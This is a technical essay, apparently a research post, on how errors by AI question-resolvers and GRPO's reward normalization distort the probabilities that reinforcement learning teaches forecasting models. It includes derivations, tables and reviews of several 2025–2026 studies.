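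Errors may also be more common elsewhere, because an earlier filter had already removed questions that an agent had flagged as ones it might not be able to resolve. The expert's own verdicts could be wrong too, although 13 minutes of careful checking is probably more reliable than the checking most training sets get. However, both models date from late 2025, and newer ones would probably do better on the same questions.

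For the expert's three annulments, the same calculation gives a rate of 3.9%, with an interval from 1.1% to 8.4%. Bosse and colleagues compare this rate favorably with Metaculus's 8%, but the difference is suggestive at best, because 8% lies inside the interval and the two rates come from different people applying different standards.

### Why the agents almost never annulled

If the 3.9% figure is right, about 58 of the 1,499 questions needed annulling, but the system annulled only five. All five annulments came from Opus, and the Gemini agents on their own would have annulled none.

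Bosse and colleagues attribute this to Gemini 3 Pro's tendency to accept snippets from search results without checking whether the criteria allowed their sources. Questions need annulling mainly when the permitted source has no answer, so an agent that accepts any source will rarely detect this.

One question was whether the US Department of Transportation would list any 2025 road-safety grants on its awards pages between 15 October and 31 December. Gemini looked at the page in January, saw a "last updated" date inside the window and gave a verdict. But that date doesn't show what was on the page during the window. Depending on its prompt, Opus either recognized that it couldn't verify the answer or found archived copies of the page from that period.

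The prompt probably contributed. In the published version, the agent is told to resolve the question to Yes or No, and the verdict field accepts only True or False. A separate field for weaknesses lets the agent mention reasons for annulment, but only after it has chosen a verdict. The prompt also requires an argument strong enough to convince someone who has just lost money and wants the question annulled. This encourages a thorough justification, but it also pushes the agent towards defending a verdict.

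The order of the two stages made the problem worse because Opus received a question only if the three Gemini agents disagreed. When all three accepted the same unsuitable source, neither stage could annul the question. Opus, the more careful model, never examined 1,368 questions. It would be easy to fix this by giving every agent annulment as a third option, or by sending a random share of the unanimous verdicts to Opus.

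Resolvers also had trouble with events that leave little public trace. The Gemini agents found no news reports that the US Treasury had added at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list, and wrongly treated that as evidence that it hadn't. The answer was in a searchable database, but the agents Bosse and colleagues tried were generally bad at filling in search forms, loading interactive pages and extracting figures from long PDFs. A search that finds nothing is good evidence for No when the event would have been widely reported, as a US attack on Greenland would have been.

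### When similar models agree

Using several agents seems like an obvious way to catch mistakes. If three resolvers are each right 82% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

> 0.82³ + 3 × 0.82² × 0.18 = 0.91

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested this on 1,189 questions from Kalshi, using the exchange's verdicts as the correct answers. The three models were DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model (GPT-5 Nano in the paper's text, GPT-4o in its tables). All three received the same packet of up to ten web sources and could not search further.

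Individually, the models answered between 81.2% and 82.4% of questions correctly. A majority vote got 82.9% right, and weighting the votes by each model's stated confidence raised that to 83.4%. The gain was much smaller than the expected nine points because the models tended to get the same questions wrong. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors.

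All three models were wrong together on about 114 of the 1,189 questions. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on about seven, or 0.6%. The unanimous errors made up more than half of the majority vote's errors, and a trainer who checked only the questions on which the models disagreed would have missed them all.

Kota's examples suggest why. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of Saturday Night Live's 51st season. He did, but none of the ten sources mentioned it, so all three models answered No. Another was whether the S&P 500 would pass a certain level. It did, but the packet contained only old forecasts, and all three models again answered No. Adding a fourth model wouldn't have helped, since it would have read the same ten pages.

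Sometimes the models all misread the available evidence in the same way. On a question about whether a budget bill would become law with at least $800 billion in Medicaid cuts, the sources pointed to roughly $825 billion, but all three models answered No because no source explicitly confirmed that the bill had become law. In each of these examples, the event happened and the models missed it. Kota chose them as illustrations, so they don't show how common each kind of error was, but they fit the pattern in Bosse and colleagues' sanctions question, a lean towards No that a vote among models doesn't correct.

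Agreement is still useful for sorting questions. The table shows Kota's results for the majority vote, where "high" means the models' average stated confidence was above the median of 0.91.

| Vote | Confidence | Questions | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three agree | High | 563 | 97.9% |
| All three agree | Low | 415 | 75.4% |
| Two against one | Either | 211 | 57.8% |

Disagreement among resolvers is a strong warning that an answer may be wrong, but even unanimous answers were right only 88.3% of the time overall. They would have been right about 99% of the time if the resolvers' errors had been independent.

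Kota also had the models debate. Each read the others' reasoning and could change its answer before the final vote. Accuracy was only 76.1%. Kota attributes this to confidently wrong models persuading correct ones, but the counts don't really support that. The models changed just 88 answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. Their accuracy must already have been lower before the debate began, since questions with unanimous first answers were only 80.2% correct in this setup. Something else, perhaps the prompt, seems to have caused most of the drop.

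Bosse and colleagues' ensemble uses three copies of one model, so it has less variety than Kota's. The two copies with identical prompts disagreed on 70 questions, and each disagreed with the differently prompted copy on 100 to 102. Much of the disagreement came from chance differences between runs, and changing the prompt added less. Three such agents can correct an occasional mistake by one of them, but not a mistake they all tend to make.

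Human resolvers have the same problem. UMA's voters read the same rules and the same debate, and they lose money if they vote with the minority. A 98% vote is therefore much weaker evidence than the same result from people working separately. To get more independent verdicts, a trainer can vary what the resolvers read as well as who they are, for example by having one agent search the news, another query the official database and a person check a sample.

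### Leaving doubtful questions out

A resolver can also decline to answer. In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) had eight language models write short-term questions whose answers would help forecast a larger event. A resolver running Claude Sonnet 4.6 then searched a news archive for the outcomes. Its prompt requires direct evidence from within the question's window, forbids guessing and lists several reasons to return "unresolvable", including conflicting reports and missing data. The final check is to return "unresolvable" if "any doubt remains".

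This resolver declined about 8% of questions overall, a far larger share than Bosse and colleagues' agents annulled. It returned a verdict for between 86% and 95% of each model's questions. Dai and colleagues checked around 20 questions per model by hand and found that 96.9% of the Yes and No labels were correct. The error rate was therefore about 3%, compared with Bosse and colleagues' 4.9%. The samples are small and the questions differ, so the stricter rule may not explain the whole difference.

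Declining to resolve a question, like annulling it, loses the question but avoids a wrong reward, which is worthwhile if questions are plentiful. But discarding questions changes the mix of remaining events in two ways.

The first is a shift towards well-covered subjects. Half of the 50 unresolvable questions that Dai and colleagues examined failed because the data was missing, inaccessible or not detailed enough. Kota's models split on 24% of political questions but only 13% of sports questions, and a trainer who discarded every split vote would lose all of these. The forecaster would then get less practice on the subjects where reliable evidence is hardest to find. It might still forecast them well, but the trainer couldn't tell from a test set built with the same filter.

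The second is harder to notice because it depends on how the event turned out. Dai and colleagues give the example of whether at least two women would appear on the cover of *Time* in a certain period. Two covers are enough to establish Yes, but No requires checking every cover in the period. A cautious resolver will therefore keep more of the Yes outcomes than of the No outcomes. Problems of this general kind, where an event or its absence is hard to observe, accounted for 16 of the 50 unresolvable questions.

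Suppose 1,000 such questions each have a 30% chance of Yes, and every verdict the resolver gives is correct. If it can settle 95% of the true Yes events but only 80% of the true No events, the training set keeps 285 Yes and 560 No outcomes, so 33.7% are now Yes. In general, if the resolver keeps a share k₁ of the Yes outcomes and k₀ of the No outcomes, an event with probability p appears in the training set with probability

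> p × k₁ / (p × k₁ + (1 − p) × k₀)

A proper scoring rule rewards the model for reporting this new number, which would be 54.3% at p = 50%. The model becomes well calibrated on questions that pass the filter and slightly overconfident in Yes on all the others.

Metaculus warns against the extreme case, in which a question has a way to resolve Yes but no clear way to resolve No. If the event doesn't happen, the administrators can only annul the question. Then k₀ is zero, every scored outcome is Yes, and a forecaster gets the best score by answering 100%, however unlikely the event was.

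The bias can also go the other way. Dai and colleagues' resolver needs the exact time of the first qualifying event to return Yes, but for an ordinary No it uses the question's deadline. Questions about events that happened on an uncertain date will therefore drop out, leaving too many No outcomes. A trainer can't assume that the two effects cancel.

It's safer to remove questions for reasons that were visible before the outcome, such as vague criteria or a source that has never published the required figure. These filters can still narrow the range of subjects, but they don't select for Yes or No among otherwise similar questions. When doubts arise later, a person can resolve the question. At 13 minutes each, Bosse and colleagues' 131 disputed questions would take about 28 hours, or somewhat longer if disputed questions are harder than average. If that is too much work, resolving a random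 sample of the discarded questions would at least show whether Yes outcomes are as common among them as among the questions the trainer kept.

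## What wrong resolutions do to training

The resolvers described above recorded the wrong verdict on about 3% to almost a fifth of questions. In forecasting, these errors change which answer earns the most reward, so further training brings the model closer to the wrong number. For a model learning mathematics, by contrast, theory predicts that random errors roughly cancel out over thousands of questions, so training takes longer but ends in about the same place.

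### The best-rewarded answer

Suppose an event has probability p, given the information the model has. The resolver can record Yes because the event happened and it noticed, or because it made a mistake about an event that didn't happen. Let a be the false Yes rate, the share of true No events that the resolver records as Yes. Let b be the false No rate, the share of true Yes events that it records as No. The probability of a recorded Yes is then

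> r = (1 − b)p + a(1 − p)
> = a + (1 − a − b)p

The trainer has only the record, so r takes the place of p in the reward. If the model answers q, its expected Brier score is

> r(1 − q)² + (1 − r)q² = (q − r)² + r(1 − r)

which is lowest at q = r. The same goes for the log score and every other strictly proper rule, because the outcome being scored is a recorded Yes.

The table shows the answer that earns the highest reward for each of three pairs of error rates. The last column is only a rough guide because its rates come from the two wrong Yes or No verdicts that Bosse and colleagues' expert found.

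| True probability | a = 5%, b = 5% | a = 1%, b = 10% | a = 1.5%, b = 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 14.0% | 9.9% | 11.1% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 45.5% | 49.3% |
| 90% | 86.0% | 81.1% | 87.5% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 89.1% | 96.0% |

If a resolver gets 5% of Yes outcomes and 5% of No outcomes wrong, the forecast that training rewards most for an event with a 1% chance is almost six times too high. Among 10,000 such events, about 100 happen, and the resolver records 95 of them as Yes. It also records Yes for 495 of the 9,900 that don't happen. That makes 590 Yes verdicts, or 5.9% of all events, and about five in six are wrong.

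No event in that column has a best answer below 5% or above 95%, so the reward for telling rare events apart almost disappears. For example, chances of 0.1% and 1% differ by a factor of ten, but their best answers are 5.1% and 5.9%.

### The cost of an honest answer

With this resolver, a model that answers 1% for a 1% event scores worse on average than one that answers 5.9%. Under the Brier score, the difference is (r − p)², or 0.049², which is about 0.0024. Under the log score it is

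> r ln(r/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) ≈ 0.057

measured in nats, the unit of a score based on natural logarithms.

These penalties for honesty are small, but so are all average scores on rare events. With a flawless resolver, the honest answer would have an average Brier score of 0.0099 and an average log score of −0.056. The Brier penalty is about a quarter of that Brier score, and the log penalty is slightly larger in magnitude than that log score.

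For events with a 1% chance of happening, chance variation in the outcomes at first hides the scoring advantage of answering 5.9% instead of 1%. The average advantage reaches twice its standard error after about 370 such questions with the Brier score, or about 230 with the log score. A training set of 10,000 questions could easily contain that many.

A test set resolved in the same way would hide the problem. Events that the distorted model puts at 5.9% resolve Yes 5.9% of the time on that test, so its calibration looks perfect, while a model that gives the true probabilities looks far too confident that rare events won't happen. A trainer who keeps the best-scoring model will therefore keep the distorted one, unless the test questions are resolved more reliably than the training questions.

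### When the resolver misses events

A resolver that records No whenever it finds no report of an event will miss more events than it invents, so its two error rates will differ. The column with a = 1% and b = 10% shows this case. The best answer for a rare event stays close to the true probability, but for an event with a 90% chance it drops to 81%.

Subtracting p from r gives the size of the shift:

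> r − p = a(1 − p) − bp

False Yes verdicts therefore matter most for unlikely events and false No verdicts for likely ones. The two effects cancel at p = a/(a + b), which is about 9% here. For any likelier event, the answer with the best expected score is below the true probability, and it reaches 50% only when the event has a 55% chance of happening. At p = 1%, a forecaster that reports the true probability instead loses only about 0.0001 in expected score under the Brier score and 0.003 nats under the log score, but at p = 90% it loses 0.0079 and 0.036 nats.

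The overall error rate is a poor measure of this damage. If 30% of events happen, roughly the share in Bosse and colleagues' set, the resolver with 5% errors of each kind gets 5% of all questions wrong. The resolver that misses events gets 3.7% wrong, but it moves the best answer for an event with a 90% chance more than twice as far.

Error rates also differ between subjects, and a model can learn these differences. Suppose a resolver never records a false Yes but misses 2% of well-reported events and 18% of obscure ones. If both kinds of event have a 50% chance of happening, the best-scoring forecasts are 49% for well-reported events and 41% for obscure ones.

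### A score that allows for the errors

If the trainer knows a and b, it can change the score so that the forecaster again gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. The method comes from research on classifiers, programs that sort things into categories. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues showed how to train a classifier on labels that are sometimes wrong in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013). Liu, Wang and Chen applied the same formula to probability forecasts in *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2022).

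Write S(q, 1) for the score that an answer q should earn if the event happens, and S(q, 0) for the score if it doesn't. Let J = 1 − a − b. A flawless resolver has J = 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the events has J = 0. The corrected scores are:

> Recorded Yes: [(1 − a)S(q, 1) − bS(q, 0)] / J
> Recorded No: [(1 − b)S(q, 0) − aS(q, 1)] / J

We can check them by averaging over the resolver's errors, separately for events that happen and events that don't. If the event happens, the record is Yes with probability 1 − b and No with probability b. If it doesn't, the record is Yes with probability a and No with probability 1 − a.

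> Event happens: [(1 − b)(1 − a) − ab] S(q, 1) / J = S(q, 1)
> It doesn't: [(1 − a)(1 − b) − ab] S(q, 0) / J = S(q, 0)

In each line, the terms with the other score cancel, and the bracket equals 1 − a − b, which is J. The model's average score is therefore the same as it would be with correct verdicts, whatever the event's probability.

For the Brier score, the correction has a particularly simple form. The trainer scores the squared distance to an adjusted outcome, which is (1 − a)/J for a recorded Yes and −a/J for a recorded No. With 5% errors of each kind, these are 1.056 and −0.056 instead of 1 and 0. For a 1% event the adjusted outcome averages

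> 0.059 × 1.056 − 0.941 × 0.056 ≈ 0.01

so 1% is again the best answer. (The full formula also adds a constant to every rollout's reward on a given question, but GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's mean.)

The log score is harder to correct. On a recorded Yes, the corrected reward contains the term −b ln(1 − q), which grows without limit as the answer approaches 100%. If the trainer clips answers at 99.9%, an answer at that limit receives a reward of 0.38 on a recorded Yes and −7.3 on a recorded No. An answer of 95% receives 0.11 on a recorded Yes. The corrected reward is still right on average, but individual questions produce very large updates. Natarajan and colleagues state their result for bounded losses, which include the Brier score but not the unclipped log score.

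Even with the Brier score, the correction has a price. By Liu and colleagues' formula, the variance of the corrected score is

> r(1 − r) × (S(q, 1) − S(q, 0))² / J²

With correct verdicts, p(1 − p) would replace r(1 − r) and J would be 1. Compared with that case, 5% errors of each kind raise the variance by 23% for a 50% event. For a 1% event, they make it almost seven times as large, mostly because the resolver records many more Yes verdicts than there are events. The variance of the difference between two rollouts' rewards, which GRPO uses, rises by the same factors. A trainer would therefore need about seven times as many questions on 1% events to learn as much as it would from correct verdicts.

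### Finding out the error rates

The formula needs a and b, and small errors in them matter. If the trainer assumes rates a′ and b′, the best-rewarded answer becomes (r − a′)/(1 − a′ − b′). Suppose the trainer assumes 5% for both, but the real false Yes rate is 2%. A 1% event is then recorded as Yes 2.9% of the time, and the formula gives −2.3%. A probability can't be negative, so the best-rewarded answer is 0%. The correction has therefore moved that answer from 2.9%, which was too high, to 0%, which rules the event out.

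Precise estimates take a long time. Measuring a 5% false Yes rate to within one percentage point either way requires checking about 1,800 events that really didn't happen. At the 13 minutes per question that Bosse and colleagues' expert needed, this would take almost 400 hours. The trainer would also have to check some events that did happen to find b.

*Peer Loss Functions* (2019) describes the need to know error rates as the bottleneck in using such methods. *Replication Markets* (2020) applied this kind of scoring to forecasts of whether scientific studies would replicate, and says the remaining challenge is to find a substitute verdict with known error rates.

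A trainer can avoid manual checking by comparing resolvers with each other. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) shows how to estimate the error rates a and b without any verdicts known to be correct. The method uses how often one resolver reports Yes, how often two both do, and how often three all do. These frequencies determine a and b if the trainer knows whether more than half of the events in the set happen and the resolvers' errors are independent given the true outcome.

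Language-model resolvers violate the independence condition badly, as Kota's experiment showed. If three resolvers always made the same mistakes, they would always agree, and the method would estimate their error rate as zero. The method could still work with resolvers that read different sources, but I would want to check its estimates manually first.

The correction also requires error rates that are the same for every question it is applied to. In the earlier example, the resolver missed 2% of well-reported events and 18% of obscure ones, for an average of 10% if the two kinds are equally common. If the trainer corrects every question for a 10% false No rate, the best answer for an event with a 50% chance becomes 54% if the event is well reported and 46% if it is obscure. Using a separate rate for each subject would fix this, but each rate would need its own sample. *Learning from Binary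 Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) covers the harder case where the rates vary from one example to the next.

A trainer could also leave the reward alone and convert the finished model's answers with p = (r − a)/J, so that 5.9% becomes 1%. This needs the same error rates, but the trainer can update them without retraining the model. However, the conversion magnifies any imprecision in the model's answers, and anyone reading the model's reasoning would find arguments for 5.9% rather than 1%.

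For most trainers, lowering the error rates seems a better use of effort than correcting for them. Correction is most useful for a large set of similar questions, such as thousands about the same kind of regulatory filing, because one careful sample can represent them all.

### Random errors in mathematics and code

Researchers have studied wrong rewards mainly in mathematics and programming, where a checker marks each answer right or wrong. Here a is the share of wrong answers the checker accepts, and b is the share of right answers it rejects. A right answer earns the reward with probability 1 − b and a wrong one with probability a. The difference between these probabilities is J = 1 − a − b, so right answers earn more on average whenever J is above zero.

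*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models how J affects GRPO training. In this model, wrong answers die out if J is positive, take over if it is negative, and show no systematic change if it is zero. Errors that leave J positive affect how fast the trained model improves but not where it ends up. At J = 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps.

Researchers tested this in January 2026 by training a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 10,239 Python problems. The model made eight attempts at each problem, and the researchers flipped verdicts on individual attempts at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems. The table shows averages over five runs, each after two passes through the data.

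| J | Wrong answers accepted (a) | Right answers rejected (b) | Problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The threshold at zero is very clear. The model learned something even from a checker that rejected 70% of right answers, but it lost nearly all its ability when trained with one slightly worse than chance. The evidence that errors don't change where training ends up is weaker, because the runs with errors were still behind when training stopped after 1,410 steps. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell where the runs would have ended up. Their theory also predicts a different endpoint if the trainer adds a penalty for moving away from the original model, as many do.

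At J = 0.3, accepting wrong answers did more harm than rejecting right ones. The theory doesn't obviously explain this, since it predicts that late in training, progress is faster if the checker never rejects a right answer. For a forecaster, which error is worse depends on how likely the events are, as the formula for the shift shows.

Independent flips are artificial errors. In practice, the error is often in a problem's answer key, so the checker consistently misgrades every attempt at that problem. Zhu and Kang studied this kind of error in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (March 2026). An earlier study had found that a model trained on entirely wrong answer keys did almost as well as one trained on correct keys. Zhu and Kang rechecked the supposedly wrong keys and found that 16.4% were correct, for example because a problem had several valid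 answers or the checker failed to recognize an equivalent form.

After removing these, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 12,769 problems whose answer keys really were wrong. It scored 8.5 to 10 percentage points below the same model trained on correct keys, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. As the share of wrong keys rose from 10% to 100%, the loss grew from 1.5 points to 9.8. They also tried five refinements of GRPO, including one that corrects for known error rates, but none did noticeably better than the basic method when half the keys were wrong.

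Zhu and Kang then looked at errors people had made. They took 600 examples from a widely used set of questions with matching database queries and found that 372 needed correction. Five models trained on the original version were 5 to 12 points less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected one.

A month later, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) reported much more tolerance of wrong answers in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* They replaced a share of the correct answers in the training data with the wrong answer the model gave most often. With up to 30% of the answers wrong, most results stayed close to those from clean data. Qwen models kept improving on mathematics and science even with 70% wrong. Llama models got worse in those subjects once 50% were wrong, as did Qwen on graph puzzles, which are rare in its pretraining text.

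Llama's training reward on mathematics rose almost equally fast however many answer keys were wrong, apparently because the model memorized wrong answers about as easily as right ones. A rising training reward is therefore no evidence that the verdicts used to compute it are correct.

Gupta and Joshi (2026) try to reconcile such results in *Checking the Checkers*, an October review of 58 studies. They conclude that the kind of error matters more than its frequency. Random errors mostly slow learning, although they can also lower the final result if training has a fixed length or penalizes moving away from the original model. Wrong answer keys that match the model's own mistakes gradually reduce accuracy. The most dangerous errors are those a model can learn to trigger, which a later section covers.

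This explains why Zhu and Kang's results look so much worse than those of Lv and colleagues, another study in the review. Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on a random 40% of questions, and their Qwen model still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without flips. Not every model tolerates this much error, as a Llama model collapsed at 30%. The distinction can't explain the gap between Zhu and Kang and Rahman and colleagues, because both used the model's own wrong answers. But their findings are closer than their titles suggest. A loss of 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys is hard to tell from "close to clean", and both found greater harm at higher rates.

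The review also covers attempts to correct for known error rates. With errors created for the experiment, one correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers the gains were smaller, 1.2 to 2.8 points in one study and up to 6.7 in another. When wrong answer keys matched the model's own mistakes, the correction failed even when the experimenters supplied the true error rates. The same failure could occur in forecasting, because a resolver and a forecaster built on similar models may misread the same evidence.

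### What carries over to forecasting

None of these three experiments trained a forecaster, but the threshold at J = 0 does carry over to how a forecaster learns to rank events. Because r = a + Jp, a likelier event has a higher best answer whenever J is positive, so the model can still learn to rank events correctly. If J is negative, it would learn to rank them backwards.

The theory's reassuring result doesn't carry over from mathematics to forecasting. In mathematics, a checker with J = 0.3 still gives right answers a higher average reward than wrong ones, and the model can in principle keep improving until it is nearly always right. A resolver with 35% errors of each kind also has J = 0.3. But a forecaster trained on its verdicts scores best by answering 35% for an event with a 1% chance and 62% for one with a 90% chance, and more data only helps it reach those wrong probabilities sooner.

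Sampling more attempts also doesn't correct a wrong resolution, because every attempt at a forecasting question shares it. Rad and colleagues flipped each attempt's verdict separately, so if the checker misgraded one of the eight attempts, the model could still learn from the others which answers were right. With a wrong resolution, sampling 80 attempts instead of eight only gives a more precise estimate of what that resolution rewards.

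In mathematics and code, errors shared by a whole group of attempts haven't been especially harmful. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which flipping the rewards for up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within two points of the clean run, while flipping 10% of individual attempts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. One likely reason is that attempts at a problem are often all right or all wrong. Flipping all their rewards leaves them equal, so the model learns nothing from them either way. Attempts at a forecasting question usually give different probabilities, and when they do, a wrong resolution always affects what the model learns.

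The push is also lopsided on rare events. Suppose three rollouts give an unlikely event probabilities of 1%, 3% and 10%. The table shows their advantages under the Brier score with only the mean subtracted.

| Rollout's answer | Advantage if recorded No | Advantage if recorded Yes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | +0.0036 | −0.0698 |
| 3% | +0.0028 | −0.0306 |
| 10% | −0.0063 | +0.1003 |

The 1% answer needs about 20 correct No verdicts to make up for one false Yes. A resolver with a 5% false Yes rate gives only 19 for each false Yes, so training on its verdicts would push the model away from 1% even if none of the events happened.

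More accurate resolutions can change that ratio, but more rollouts can't. Halving both error rates to 2.5% lowers the best-scoring forecast for a 1% event from 5.9% to about 3.5%. A trainer with money left over is likely to improve forecasts of rare events more by resolving the same questions again from different sources than by sampling more answers.

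## What a model can learn from a single correct outcome

Even if every resolution is correct, the trainer knows only whether each event happened, and a Yes is compatible with a 60% chance as well as a 70% one. Good forecasts score better on average than bad ones, but it takes many questions to measure the difference reliably.

### How many outcomes it takes

Take events with a true probability of 70%, and compare a model that answers 70% with one that answers 60%. If an event happens, their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.16, so the better model gains 0.07. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.49 and 0.36, and the better model loses 0.13. Its average gain per question is

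> 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01

The two results are 0.20 apart, so the standard deviation of the gain is

> 0.20 × √(0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.092

or more than nine times the gain itself. Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average gain is 0.092/√n. The expected gain reaches two standard errors when

> n = (2 × 0.0917 / 0.01)² ≈ 336

It takes about 340 questions to tell the two models apart, and even then there is about a 2% chance that the 60% model has the better total score. After ten questions, the 70% model is ahead only 65% of the time. With the log score, the same calculation gives about 350 questions.

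More generally, if one model reports the true probability p and the other is off by d, the expected Brier gain is d² and its standard deviation is 2d√(p(1 − p)). The number of questions needed is therefore

> n = 16p(1 − p) / d²

| True probability | Other model's answer | Expected gain per question | Questions needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 50% | 0.04 | 84 |
| 70% | 60% | 0.01 | 336 |
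| 70% | 65% | 0.0025 | 1,344 |
| 70% | 69% | 0.0001 | 33,600 |
| 5% | 10% | 0.0025 | 304 |
| 1% | 2% | 0.0001 | 1,584 |

Sampling more rollouts doesn't reduce the number of questions needed, because all the rollouts on a question share its outcome. Related questions also provide less information than independent ones. If questions come in groups of ten whose outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, the comparison between 70% and 60% needs about 1,850 questions instead of 336.

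Updating a model on one question also changes its answers to others, so a fault is easier to detect when more questions share it. With 10,000 questions at around 70%, if a model's forecasts are all 1.8 percentage points too low, its loss in score reaches two standard errors. If the fault affects only 100 of the questions, the error must be about 18 points to be as clear. Training on outcomes should therefore correct a general habit, such as overconfidence on every subject, long before it corrects a mistaken belief about Chilean elections.

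### Arithmetic answers as coin flips

If a trainer knew the true probability, it could score forecasts against that number instead of the outcome. The 70% answer would then beat 60% by 0.01 on every question, without any noise. Levy compared these two kinds of feedback in his October 2025 Oxford thesis. The true probabilities of real events are unknown, so he used GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and kept only those with answers between 25 and 75. He then trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small language model, in three ways:

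- **True values.** The reward depends on the squared distance between the model's answer and the correct one.
- **Coin flips.** The correct answer becomes a probability. If it is 60, the model is scored against 100 with a 60% chance and against 0 with a 40% chance.
- **Format only.** The model earns a reward for laying out its answer properly, whatever the number.

Levy measured how often the model's answer exactly matched the original one. After 512 problems, the share of exact matches was about 0.75 with true values, 0.65 with coin flips and 0.675 with the format reward alone. Repeating the coin-flip training with different flips gave a standard deviation of 0.025.

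Levy concludes that the noise usually did active harm. He has strong evidence that coin flips are worse than true values, with a gap of four standard deviations. But the gap between coin flips and the format reward is only one standard deviation, and in one of his two initial runs the flips came closer to the true-value result. Levy also says that training on true probabilities is orders of magnitude faster, but a comparison after 512 problems can't establish that.

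The formula above may explain why the model learned so little from 512 flips. For answers near 50, 512 outcomes can reveal a consistent error of about nine points. If the correct answer is 60, a model that answers 30 falls two standard errors behind one that answers 60 after about 43 flips, whereas a model that answers 63 takes about 4,300. Levy's measure counts 63 as wrong, even though a forecaster that gives 63% instead of 60% has done nearly as well as possible. The test therefore demands more precision than forecasting does.

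Levy also trained models of up to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on resolved questions from Metaculus and Manifold, another forecasting site. The models could look up old versions of Wikipedia articles up to five times per question. They consistently ended by answering 50% to everything, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. Levy thinks final outcomes were too noisy a signal at this scale, and he got better results by using market prices as the target.

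In a note added in October 2026, he writes that these experiments used GRPO with its usual division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. He regrets keeping the division and believes that it weakens his outcome-based results.

### How the division creates overconfidence

The opening section explained that this division moves the best-rewarded answer from 70% to about 84%. Bereket and Leskovec derive the reason. Let S(q, 1) be the reward for answering q when the event happens and S(q, 0) the reward when it doesn't. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average rewards of the model's current answers in those two cases. Without the division, the average push on an answer q is proportional to

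> p[S(q, 1) − μ₁] + (1 − p)[S(q, 0) − μ₀]

Since μ₁ and μ₀ don't depend on q, this is highest at the answer with the best expected score, which is p under a proper scoring rule.

Now let σ₁ and σ₀ be the standard deviations of the group's rewards on a Yes and on a No. With the division, the average push is approximately

> (p/σ₁)[S(q, 1) − μ₁] + ((1 − p)/σ₀)[S(q, 0) − μ₀]

for large groups. The effect is the same as giving Yes outcomes a weight of 1/σ₁ and No outcomes a weight of 1/σ₀, which moves the best answer to

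> (p/σ₁) / (p/σ₁ + (1 − p)/σ₀)

This equals p only if the two standard deviations are the same.

They usually differ once the rollouts cluster around some answer m. The standard deviations are then proportional to how steeply the reward changes at m, which for the Brier score is 2(1 − m) on a Yes and 2m on a No. For the log score, the slopes are 1/m and 1/(1 − m). In both cases σ₁/σ₀ equals (1 − m)/m. Every smooth proper scoring rule has this ratio, because honest reporting is optimal only if the two slopes, weighted by the chances of Yes and No, cancel at the true probability. Putting the ratio into the formula gives a simple result in terms of odds, the probability of Yes divided by the probability of No:

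> best-rewarded odds = true odds × current odds

An event with a 70% chance has true odds of 7/3, or 2.33. If the rollouts cluster at 70%, the odds that earn the highest reward are 2.33 × 2.33 = 5.44, or a probability of 84%. Once the rollouts cluster there, the best-rewarded answer becomes 93%, then 97%, and so on up to the highest answer available. If the true probability is below 50%, the true odds are less than one, and the same process drives the answers towards zero.

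Bereket and Leskovec confirmed the effect on real biology experiments that used CRISPR interference, which turns down a chosen gene in a cell. Qwen3-4B had to give the probability that turning down the gene would strongly affect a trait described by 15 marker genes. Half the answers in the data were Yes. The model was rewarded with the log score and tested on genes it hadn't trained on.

The study measured calibration error by sorting the forecasts into ten bins and averaging the gap between the mean forecast and the share of Yes outcomes in each. It also measured ranking, the chance that a random question that resolved Yes gets a higher forecast than a random question that resolved No. RLOO and PPO are other reinforcement learning methods that don't divide by the group's standard deviation.

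| Training method | Calibration error | Ranking | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO with the division | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without it | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

A trainer who tracked only accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, would hardly have noticed the fault. Ye and colleagues found the same pattern with a much larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, on real-world events. With the division, the model's Brier and log scores worsened steadily during training, whichever score served as the reward. The model picked the right outcome about as often as before, but its probabilities were too extreme.

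Dividing the rewards affects Levy's two experiments differently. When the reward uses true values, each arithmetic problem has only one possible target, so the division doesn't change which answer is best. A coin flip has two possible targets, and the division can push an answer of 60 towards 69 and then higher. Since all the correct answers lie between 25 and 75, an extreme answer is always wrong. The division may therefore have put the coin flips at a disadvantage, though Levy would have to repeat the test without it to measure the effect.

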